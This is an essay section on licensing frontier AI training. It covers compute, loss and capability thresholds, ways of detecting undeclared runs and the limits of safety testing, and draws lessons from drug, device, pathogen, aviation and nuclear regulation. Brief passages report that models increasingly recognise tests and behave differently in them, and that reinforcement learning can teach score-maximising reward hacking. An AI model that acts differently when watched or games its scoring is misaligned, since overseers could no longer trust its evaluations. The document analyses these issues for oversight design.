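A licensing agency can refuse a dangerous training run only if it knows about the run and can tell it apart from thousands of harmless ones. Most proposals sort runs by training compute, a choice that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends in detail. A developer can estimate the compute before a run and track it during the run, and a cloud company can confirm the total without seeing the developer's code or data. A threshold of 10^26 operations also spares small developers, because reaching it would cost about $140 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which roughly serves the regulator's aim.

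Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help decide which precautions it must take. Because some large models are harmless and some small ones are not, a compute threshold is a sensible way to decide who must apply for a licence but a poor basis for granting one.

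### Counting the operations

An inspector who knows what hardware a developer used can calculate

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose they achieved a third of their top speed. Over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, the total is

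25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 1/3 × 8.2 × 10^6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25.

If the chips ran at a quarter of their top speed, the estimate would be 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and if they ran at half, it would be 3.2 × 10^25. Both figures are well below a threshold of 10^26, but for a model closer to the threshold, the same uncertainty could determine whether the estimate falls above or below it.

Before a run, officials can instead estimate the amount of computation from the design. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 230 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 230 billion × 15 trillion operations, again about 2.1 × 10^25. After the run, an inspector can compare the results of the two methods. If the hardware did three times as much work as the design required, the developer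 should be able to explain what the rest was for.

Adding up the computing used in a training run is easier than deciding what to include. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several difficult cases. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, or let a model keep learning after release. All of these use computing, and a statute would have to specify what counts toward the threshold. Companies would have reason to prefer whichever interpretation kept them below it.

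Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, partly because later stages usually added about 1 per cent and other companies often do the fine-tuning. That was reasonable in 2024. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the later stages, and they expected reinforcement learning to grow. A definition that left out reinforcement learning would now exclude a major source of new capabilities. The FRONTIER Act includes it.

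Outsiders cannot reliably estimate training compute without the developer's records. Willison (2025) quotes a commentator who reports that Anthropic told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars. At the rental price above, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 operations. A regulator that relied on press estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five, so it needs a legal right to see the developer's logs.

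### Why a fixed threshold decays

Training compute was a good guide to capability while companies improved their models mainly by pretraining bigger ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1 was well ahead of other frontier models, particularly in mathematics and coding. Even o1-mini, a much smaller version that almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations, outperformed many frontier models in those subjects. Such models also perform better when they have longer to think about a question, and a count of training operations doesn't reflect that improvement.

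In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws tied to the scale of pretraining would lose their target as companies found other ways to make progress. Later evidence mostly supports him. Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. The best score on a capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Caputo also thought pretraining might be stalling because good training data was running out, and that now looks wrong. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has advanced quickly since GPT-5.3. Developers now have at least two ways to make a model more capable, and the same number of operations can produce very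 different amounts of capability.

Anthropic supplied the most damaging evidence against the 10^26 threshold on 4 December 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, and some of those models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post suggests that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations. The threshold might therefore catch Anthropic's best model in a given year but miss several that are nearly as good.

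Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, likewise said that the 10^26 threshold could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold would probably cover more of its own models than of theirs. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have proposed the change to escape regulation.

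Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly a threshold goes out of date. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on a single scale, then compared each model's capability C with its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

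e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. With the chips from the earlier example, the first developer to reach it would need 100,000 chips for 29 days, at a cost of about $140 million. Two years later, a developer could reach it with 1,000 chips in 80 days for about $4 million, even if chips had become no cheaper. The computation needed would fall below Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months.

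The sixfold figure is only a central estimate. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for just three families of models, all made by Meta, and the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean the threshold does not decay, while a factor of 50 would mean the same capability needs only 4 × 10^22 operations after two years. Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve at the same rate for large and small runs, which they could not test. But Anthropic's statement fits rapid decay much better than no decay.

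A fixed threshold can still catch the first developers to reach a dangerous capability, even if it misses later ones, and that early notice may be useful. If a model can find flaws in common software, 15 months of notice gives maintainers time to use the same ability to fix them. The notice is less useful against a model that helps people make a pathogen, unless governments use the time to build defences that take years to prepare.

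Lowering the threshold sixfold every year would keep the same capability covered but would also bring in many more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. If 100 of them arrived in one year, and each review took as much work as in the earlier staffing estimate, the agency would need 400 specialists instead of 60. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that a regulator must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

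Heim and Koessler recognise that better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that models of a certain size are harmless is a reason to raise it. An official therefore needs both the power to change the threshold and evidence from tests about which way to move it.

### Loss, capability and company size

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike compute, loss also reflects better pretraining methods, which can lower it without changing the number of operations.

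Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
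|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with almost identical losses. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed scoring system can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task.

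Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning improves a model without reducing its loss. Mint's *Explained* lists other weaknesses he concedes, including the difficulty of comparing companies that measure loss on different texts. A regulator could measure every model on its own secret text. That would solve part of the problem, but companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score.

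Measured capability is closer to what the public cares about. For example, a law could apply to any model that completes a realistic attack on a company's network in more than half of trials. But nobody can run that test before a model exists, so a capability trigger suits a licence to release a model, or a check during training, better than a licence to start training. A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, unless outsiders do the testing.

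A general capability score can hide differences in specific abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that used images. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ a good deal in their ability to break into computers. The same team tested whether its method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise it did so within two to three months, but in simulations with no acceleration it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time. The method is accurate enough to justify asking a company some questions, but it is a weak basis for stopping the company's work.

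Evaluators at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, report that the capabilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, would regulate the developer. The law would cover any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing, exceeded a certain amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. An auditor can check a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and a spending threshold does not depend on which technique is currently popular. The law would also cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an employee.

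A trigger based on a company's total spending would have covered all of Anthropic's models, whatever their size. But it would miss a small group that copies a known method cheaply. If a dangerous capability costs $4 million two years after its discovery, many organisations that spend too little to meet the trigger could afford it. The trigger also doesn't identify which of a company's projects need permission. Large developers run experiments constantly, and an agency that had to approve each one would either stop the company's research or approve experiments without reviewing them.

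Experiments too small to reach a regulatory threshold matter because they produce better training methods. A thousand runs of 10^23 operations use as much computing as one run of 10^26, but none of them comes near a threshold. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the total computing that a company uses to make models more capable. Safety research and service to customers would be largely exempt, which would tempt a company to relabel capabilities work as one of these. A tax credit for security research would create a similar temptation. Westover and Sheffield therefore prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work to one that wrongly excludes some capabilities work.

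| Trigger | When an official can know it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the run | Capable models that use efficient methods; gains from longer thinking |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast before the run; measured after pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning and reasoning |
| Measured capability | At checkpoints and after training | Theft or accidents early in the run; abilities that testers fail to bring out |
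| Company's research spending | Before any run | Small developers; which project is risky |
| Total computing for capability research | Continuously, with access to logs | Work that the company mislabels; small developers |

A combination works better than any of these alone. Officials could require large spenders to report all planned runs above 10^25 operations, and any company to report a run above 10^26. They could then extend the rules to a smaller developer's model if tests showed it was dangerous. The main gap would be a small developer that nobody had thought to test, and finding it depends on tracking the hardware.

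### Finding an undeclared run

Training a frontier model takes specialised chips that few companies make, so a regulator could start with sales records. American export controls are the best available test of how well a government can track chips after a sale, because the US government has tried for years to keep the most advanced ones from Chinese companies.

In October 2025 The New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had helped Chinese customers get around US export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted them. If each chip cost $40,000, including servers, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. Whether or not Megaspeed had done anything wrong, officials were trying to find out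 after the sale who was using enough hardware for a frontier training run.

Even a perfect register of chips would not show a regulator who is using them, because companies can rent chips remotely. A Chinese company can use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet without the chips ever entering China. The United States tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, about four years after its first controls on AI chips. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, which suggests that this access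 mattered a great deal. The rule is about two weeks old, so there is no useful evidence yet on whether data centres obey it.

Enforcing a licence at home is easier than the discouraging record suggests. A domestic developer has offices that inspectors can visit and assets that courts can seize. It also wants to sell its model openly, which would be harder if it had trained the model illegally. An American licence would do nothing about foreign training runs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists smuggling among the ways Chinese developers keep up, along with copying methods that American companies have shown to work.

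A data centre with 100,000 chips might draw 140 megawatts, including cooling, and nobody can hide such a large power connection from the electricity company. A cluster of 1,000 chips would draw 1.4 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a commercial site. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, as Caputo recounts. A cluster just below that line, working at 40 per cent of capacity, could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days and 2.8 × 10^24 in about 19 hours. If a regulator lowered the threshold for training, it would therefore also have to lower the capacity at which data centres must register. It would also have to watch more than the famous companies, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing.

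A cloud company knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer rents and for how long. A law could require it to verify the identity of anyone who rents 1,000 connected chips for a month and to report the customer to the regulator. A customer could try to evade this rule by splitting the work among several cloud companies under different names. Pretraining is hard to split because the chips must exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to split because much of the computing is used to run copies of the model as they attempt tasks, and the copies can run in separate places. To a cloud company, this activity also looks rather like ordinary use of a finished model.

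An inspector with access to a developer's logs and staff can learn much more than an outsider can. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interview its researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that Anthropic had redacted much of the report because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. A government inspector could see the redacted parts, but the public would still have to trust the inspector.

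Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model, but without inspection, outsiders cannot confirm this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The claim is probably true, because the company mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. An inspector who could read the chip logs could check the claim directly.

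Whistleblowers are the best source for the cases that hardware records miss. A log may show three separate runs of 4 × 10^25 operations, while the engineers know that the company planned a single run of 1.2 × 10^26 and split it to avoid the law. Protecting whistleblowers by law costs the government little, and officials can check a specific tip against the logs in a few days. An employee would take a far greater risk by reporting a violation in a country where the government itself is breaking an agreement.

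Agreements between countries would need methods that work without that kind of trust. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. The developer would keep detailed records of each run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to check that the recorded training produces those weights. They would learn how large the run was without watching all of it. The method also requires a count of the chips in each country, and the Megaspeed case shows how difficult that is even for the country whose companies design them.

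Cheaper training makes verification harder every year. backslashN worries that plans for international agreements assume governments can monitor every cluster large enough to be dangerous, when Anthropic's figures suggest that much smaller clusters may soon be enough. This objection is serious for an agreement meant to last decades, but less so for one meant to slow the leaders for two or three years. Small groups can copy efficient methods only after someone discovers them, and most of the discoveries have come from companies with very large numbers of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the American lead.

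### What a test result can justify

Even if a regulator has found a training run and measured it correctly, it has no model to test when deciding whether to grant a training licence. Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss quite well from its size and data, but they can't tell from that forecast which abilities will appear.

Once the model exists, a test can provide good grounds for refusing a licence. If the model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital's network during a test, it has that ability, whatever objections there are to the test's methods. A test that finds no problem is much weaker evidence of safety. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it misbehaves less than once in a million uses, they would need about 3 million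 trials with no failures, all resembling real use.

Test results often do not match how models behave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that models are getting better at recognising artificial ones. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, but in an OpenAI study, the models that thought most about how testers would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Because the error can go in either direction, an official cannot correct for it by assuming that the truth is somewhat worse than the score.

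The same study found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, rank its models similarly, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison. More generally, newer models are harder to oversee than the ones they replace.

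Present tests can therefore support a refusal when they find a severe danger that the developer has not dealt with. They can also support limited permission, such as letting the developer offer the model to 1,000 vetted customers while watching for problems. They cannot show that a model is safe in general. An agency could ask whether a new model is at least as safe as one already in use. This would suit tests that are better at ranking models than at measuring absolute risk. But the agency would have to compare each model with a fixed reference. If it allowed every new model to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk would nearly double after seven models.

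## What licensing did to innovation and safety in other industries

Governments have licensed medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, and researchers have studied what happened to some of these industries when the rules changed. Most of the studies count new products or measure companies' costs, and few estimate how many injuries licensing prevented, which is harder to measure because those injuries never happened.

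### Fewer new medicines after 1962

From 1938, American manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required them to prove that a drug worked. The new law gave the FDA control over tests on people and ended automatic approval of applications when the agency missed its deadline.

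The number of new drugs then fell sharply. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a new active ingredient from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many there would have been under the old law, Peltzman assumed that companies develop drugs to suit the market they expect:

new drugs = a + b × prescriptions + c × spending on doctors − k × drugs already developed.

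The model uses the logarithms of prescriptions and spending, averaged over three years and lagged by about two to allow for development. The estimate of k was 0.67, so each year companies closed about two-thirds of the gap between the drugs they had and the drugs they wanted. The model fits the years up to 1962 well, including a fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law changed. It predicts about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, which is 25 more than were actually introduced, and Peltzman blamed the new law for the whole shortfall.

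That is a lot to conclude from 15 yearly observations and a model that includes only demand. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Scientists may already have made the easy discoveries, thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious, and better toxicology would have made testing more expensive under any law.

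All of these would have affected Britain too, so Grabowski and colleagues used it as a comparison. Britain introduced a safety review in 1963 but did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars spent on research, in 1963 prices.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
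| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| Fell by a factor of | 5.9 | 2.8 |

If American research would otherwise have declined at the British rate, the law accounts for the remaining factor of 5.9 ÷ 2.8, or about 2.1. A fuller statistical analysis gave similar results, with regulation multiplying the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase.

This is a better estimate than Peltzman's, though the British figures include only two years before 1962. British companies also sold drugs to Americans, so the American law probably made their research less productive too, in which case the true effect was larger. The law seems to have caused much of the damage to innovation, but probably not all of it.

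### Whether the missing medicines mattered

Sales figures suggest that the law did not mainly remove useless drugs, although the FDA told critics that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant. If the law had mainly removed weak products, the new drugs that followed it should have sold better on average than those that came before. In the data that Grabowski and colleagues give, the 233 new drugs of 1957–61 took 20 per cent of the market, or an average of 0.09 per cent each, while the 76 new drugs of 1967–71 took 5.5 per cent, or 0.07 per cent each.

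Peltzman also compared demand for each new drug when it appeared with demand four years later. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors, they should have learned from experience and prescribed less, but demand fell little. Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that, by Peltzman's figures, consumers each year saved about $100 million on ineffective drugs but lost $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because competition weakened. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

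At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that prescriptions do not show whether a drug is any good. He had a point, since a useless treatment for an illness that usually clears up by itself can sell well for years. Peltzman responded by checking the results against three sets of expert ratings, which classed fewer than a tenth of new drugs as ineffective both before and after 1962. A later reply, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, argues that without an official referee, cheap, poor trials drive out expensive, good ones. Doctors would then have less to learn from, and their prescriptions would be an even worse guide to a drug's value.

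Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use a few years later, so here the delay protected Americans. That may have been partly luck, since Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and that its own staff blamed one official who distrusted everything the companies told him.

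The older, milder drug law had already kept thalidomide, the usual argument for strict licensing, off the American market. About 20,000 Americans still received it from doctors whom the manufacturer had supplied for loosely supervised "experiments". Of these patients, 624 were pregnant, and ten babies were born with deformities. The case supports controlling a product while its maker is still testing it, which the 1962 law did. It is harder to use the case to defend that law's requirement that makers prove a drug is effective, and critics quoted by the Cato Institute think the FDA would have approved thalidomide even under the new law.

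Both drug studies compare a strict licence with a milder one, so they don't measure the effect of requiring a licence where none was required before, as would happen with AI training.

Some of the harm from the drug law came from the FDA's slowness. The average time to approve a new drug rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Mulligan (2022) cites research that found these reforms brought large gains to consumers with little loss of safety. An AI licensing agency could charge application fees for the same purpose from the start.

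### Medical devices and the cost of going first

Using 30 years of FDA data, Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device spent 34 per cent longer in the approval process than followers. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. A delay of this length adds more than 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

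Pioneers, the first applicants with a new kind of device, lost time because it was unclear what evidence they should submit and how officials should judge it. The novelty of the device itself had little to do with approval times. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. Written standards therefore removed most of the pioneer's delay without relaxing the formal requirements for approval. The study measured delay, not safety, so it can't show whether the quicker decisions were as good.

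Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured safety, innovation and prices by comparing types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a lower regulatory class, such as spinal implants, with similar types that stayed where they were. The FDA has three classes. Devices with the highest risk need clinical trials and full approval, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of moderate-risk devices must show that a product resembles one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. Makers of the simplest devices only have to register.

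After medical devices moved from the highest class to the middle one, patent filings and applications to the FDA tripled relative to the comparison group. Ten times as many new companies entered, and in one university hospital system the price of procedures that used the devices fell by 40 per cent. Some measures of injury rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. After devices moved from the middle to the lowest class, reports of harm fell.

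Rogers attributes the fall to lawsuits. FDA approval often protects a manufacturer from claims that its design was defective, and a company that loses this protection has more reason to be careful. The improvement was greatest among large companies, which can't escape a claim by going bankrupt. This fits Shavell's model, in which liability works well for companies that can pay for the harm they do.

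But the FDA chose to loosen the rules for devices that had been on the market long enough for their risks to be known, so the results don't support releasing an unfamiliar product without approval. The study does suggest that approval should not come with immunity from liability. If a licence protected an AI developer from every legal claim, the developer might take less care than it did before licensing.

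The rule for moderate-risk devices also resembles the proposal that a new AI model need only be as safe as one already in use. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that similarity to an older device was not enough to show that a new one was safe. A manufacturer can compare its device with one that was never properly tested, and a long series of small changes can produce a device very different from the original.

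### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone. No law prevented him from owning them. Congress responded by making laboratories register before they shipped or received the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents.

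The register proved inadequate in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five people. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, recalls that the FBI asked for a list of laboratories with anthrax and got one that was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had never transferred its stock did not have to register. In 2002 Congress extended the rules to possession and added inspections and background checks on staff. A register of AI chips based on new sales would similarly miss chips sold before it began.

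Dias and others (2010) counted the research that followed. Morse gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of funding.

| Subject of research | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which the rules do not cover | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The cost of a paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola, after adjusting for the decline in the unregulated field. The rules can't explain all of the increase. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories also became more expensive, and universities charged more of their salary costs to grants. Funding also grew quickly after 2001, and a field that suddenly gets much more money usually spends some of it less efficiently.

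Even so, research on both pathogens expanded. The number of papers rose markedly, and more institutions took part. This is the closest precedent among these cases for combining a licence with research funding, because the government made each experiment more expensive and then paid for more experiments. If an AI licence doubled the cost of research on dangerous capabilities, a previously adequate fund would pay for only half as much.

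The evidence on security is encouraging but thin. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released pathogens between 2004 and 2010, and none involved theft. Only one of 3,412 shipments went missing, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. But there is no comparable count from before the rules. A thief could also take a few cells from a flask and grow more, leaving nothing missing to report, much as someone can copy model weights without removing them. Morse worked for one of the agencies that run the programme and helped design the original rules, so a favourable reading calls for some caution.

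People with permission to handle dangerous pathogens could still misuse them. Investigators concluded that the anthrax spores used in the 2001 attacks had presumably come from a federal laboratory. The government later tightened its checks on staff who handled the worst pathogens. After scientists complained that uniform rules obstructed work on less dangerous pathogens, it also limited the strictest security to a top tier, which began with 13 agents.

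### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Aviation's safety record is the best argument for licensing. *Certified Safe*, which borrows its procedure from aviation, noted in 2024 that American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but the airliner's design did not cause it.

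Nobody knows how much of this record is due to certification. Pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation all contribute, and there is no modern airline industry with uncertified aircraft for comparison. The figure also covers only American airlines, so it leaves out the worst recent failure of American certification.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor repeatedly triggered the software. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing changed the software to let it move part of the tail about four times as far as the original safety analysis assumed, and some of the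 officials responsible did not know. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training airlines would need.

Boeing had plenty of tests and documents, but officials had assessed an earlier version of the system and relied on the manufacturer to tell them when it changed. AI developers change their models more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, and like Boeing, they would run their own tests under *Certified Safe*'s procedure. A regulator would need its own access to the current version, a rule that any large change in capability reopens the case, and the power to withdraw approval. The FAA used that power after the second crash and kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

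American nuclear reactors became far more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s as safety rules multiplied, and nuclear power is now the usual example of an industry ruined by regulation. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses outside the reactor's hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

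Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less in many of them than in the United States, and fell in some. All seven countries licensed their reactors, so licensing alone cannot explain the rise in American costs. The way officials ran the system may explain much of it. When a rule changes during construction, builders have to redo finished work, and the extra supervision is recorded as a labour cost. An AI agency that changed its security requirements during a training run could waste money in the same way.

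Neither nuclear study compares the higher costs with the accidents that the rules prevented. A full account would also have to include the effects of the energy sources used instead of nuclear power. Where expensive reactors led utilities to burn more coal, air pollution caused deaths that were outside the scope of the nuclear rules. AI licensing could have a similar side effect if it sent customers to a less careful developer abroad.

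### Small companies and thresholds

Stricter rules have tended to favour large companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that drug innovation became more concentrated in big multinational firms as the rules tightened. Among medical device makers, financially constrained firms were 25 to 52 per cent less common among pioneers than among followers. Rogers found that when the FDA loosened the rules for a type of device, innovation increased most among small firms and those with little experience of the agency. Learning how to get approval is a fixed cost, which companies with more products can spread more thinly.

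Legislators often exempt small companies from regulation, which can discourage them from growing. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties under labour law. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size, because a successful invention would push a firm with 49 employees over the threshold. These firms also responded less when demand for their products rose. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that France loses more than 5 per cent of its innovation, nearly all of it minor improvements rather than breakthroughs.

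Labour law differs greatly from AI safety, but the incentive is similar. A developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations might cut it to 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid an expensive licence. The public would lose little if the smaller model was nearly as good, but would be hardly any safer if it was nearly as dangerous. Increasing duties gradually, as the FRONTIER Act partly does, reduces the incentive to stop just below a threshold.

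Rules that don't require companies to get permission first can also remove products from the market. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, set conditions on how companies use personal data, with large fines for violations. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many apps have hardly any users, so these counts overstate the damage, but the study also estimates that total app use and the benefit to consumers would fall by about a third in the long run. It does not estimate the value of the privacy that people gained.

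These results suggest that the milder alternatives to licensing are riskier for newcomers than they first appear. A small AI company may find a clear licence cheaper than a vague duty backed by a ruinous fine, because under the licence it at least knows when it has done enough to comply.

### Harms too rare to count

Most of these studies could detect a change in everyday harm but would miss a change in the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI licence costs society $1 billion a year in delay and lost products, and the disaster it guards against would cost $500 billion. The licence pays for itself if it prevents one such disaster every 500 years. If disasters happened at that rate without a licence, a country without one would have a 92 per cent chance of seeing none in 40 years. A researcher who compared it with a licensed country over that period would probably find no difference in safety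 and a large difference in cost.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to defend any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. Anyone who proposes a licence should therefore have to explain how it would stop a particular kind of accident or theft, and test as much of that explanation as possible. For instance, an agency can hire people to try to steal a dummy file of weights from licensed and unlicensed data centres, without waiting for a real theft.

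### How far the evidence applies to AI

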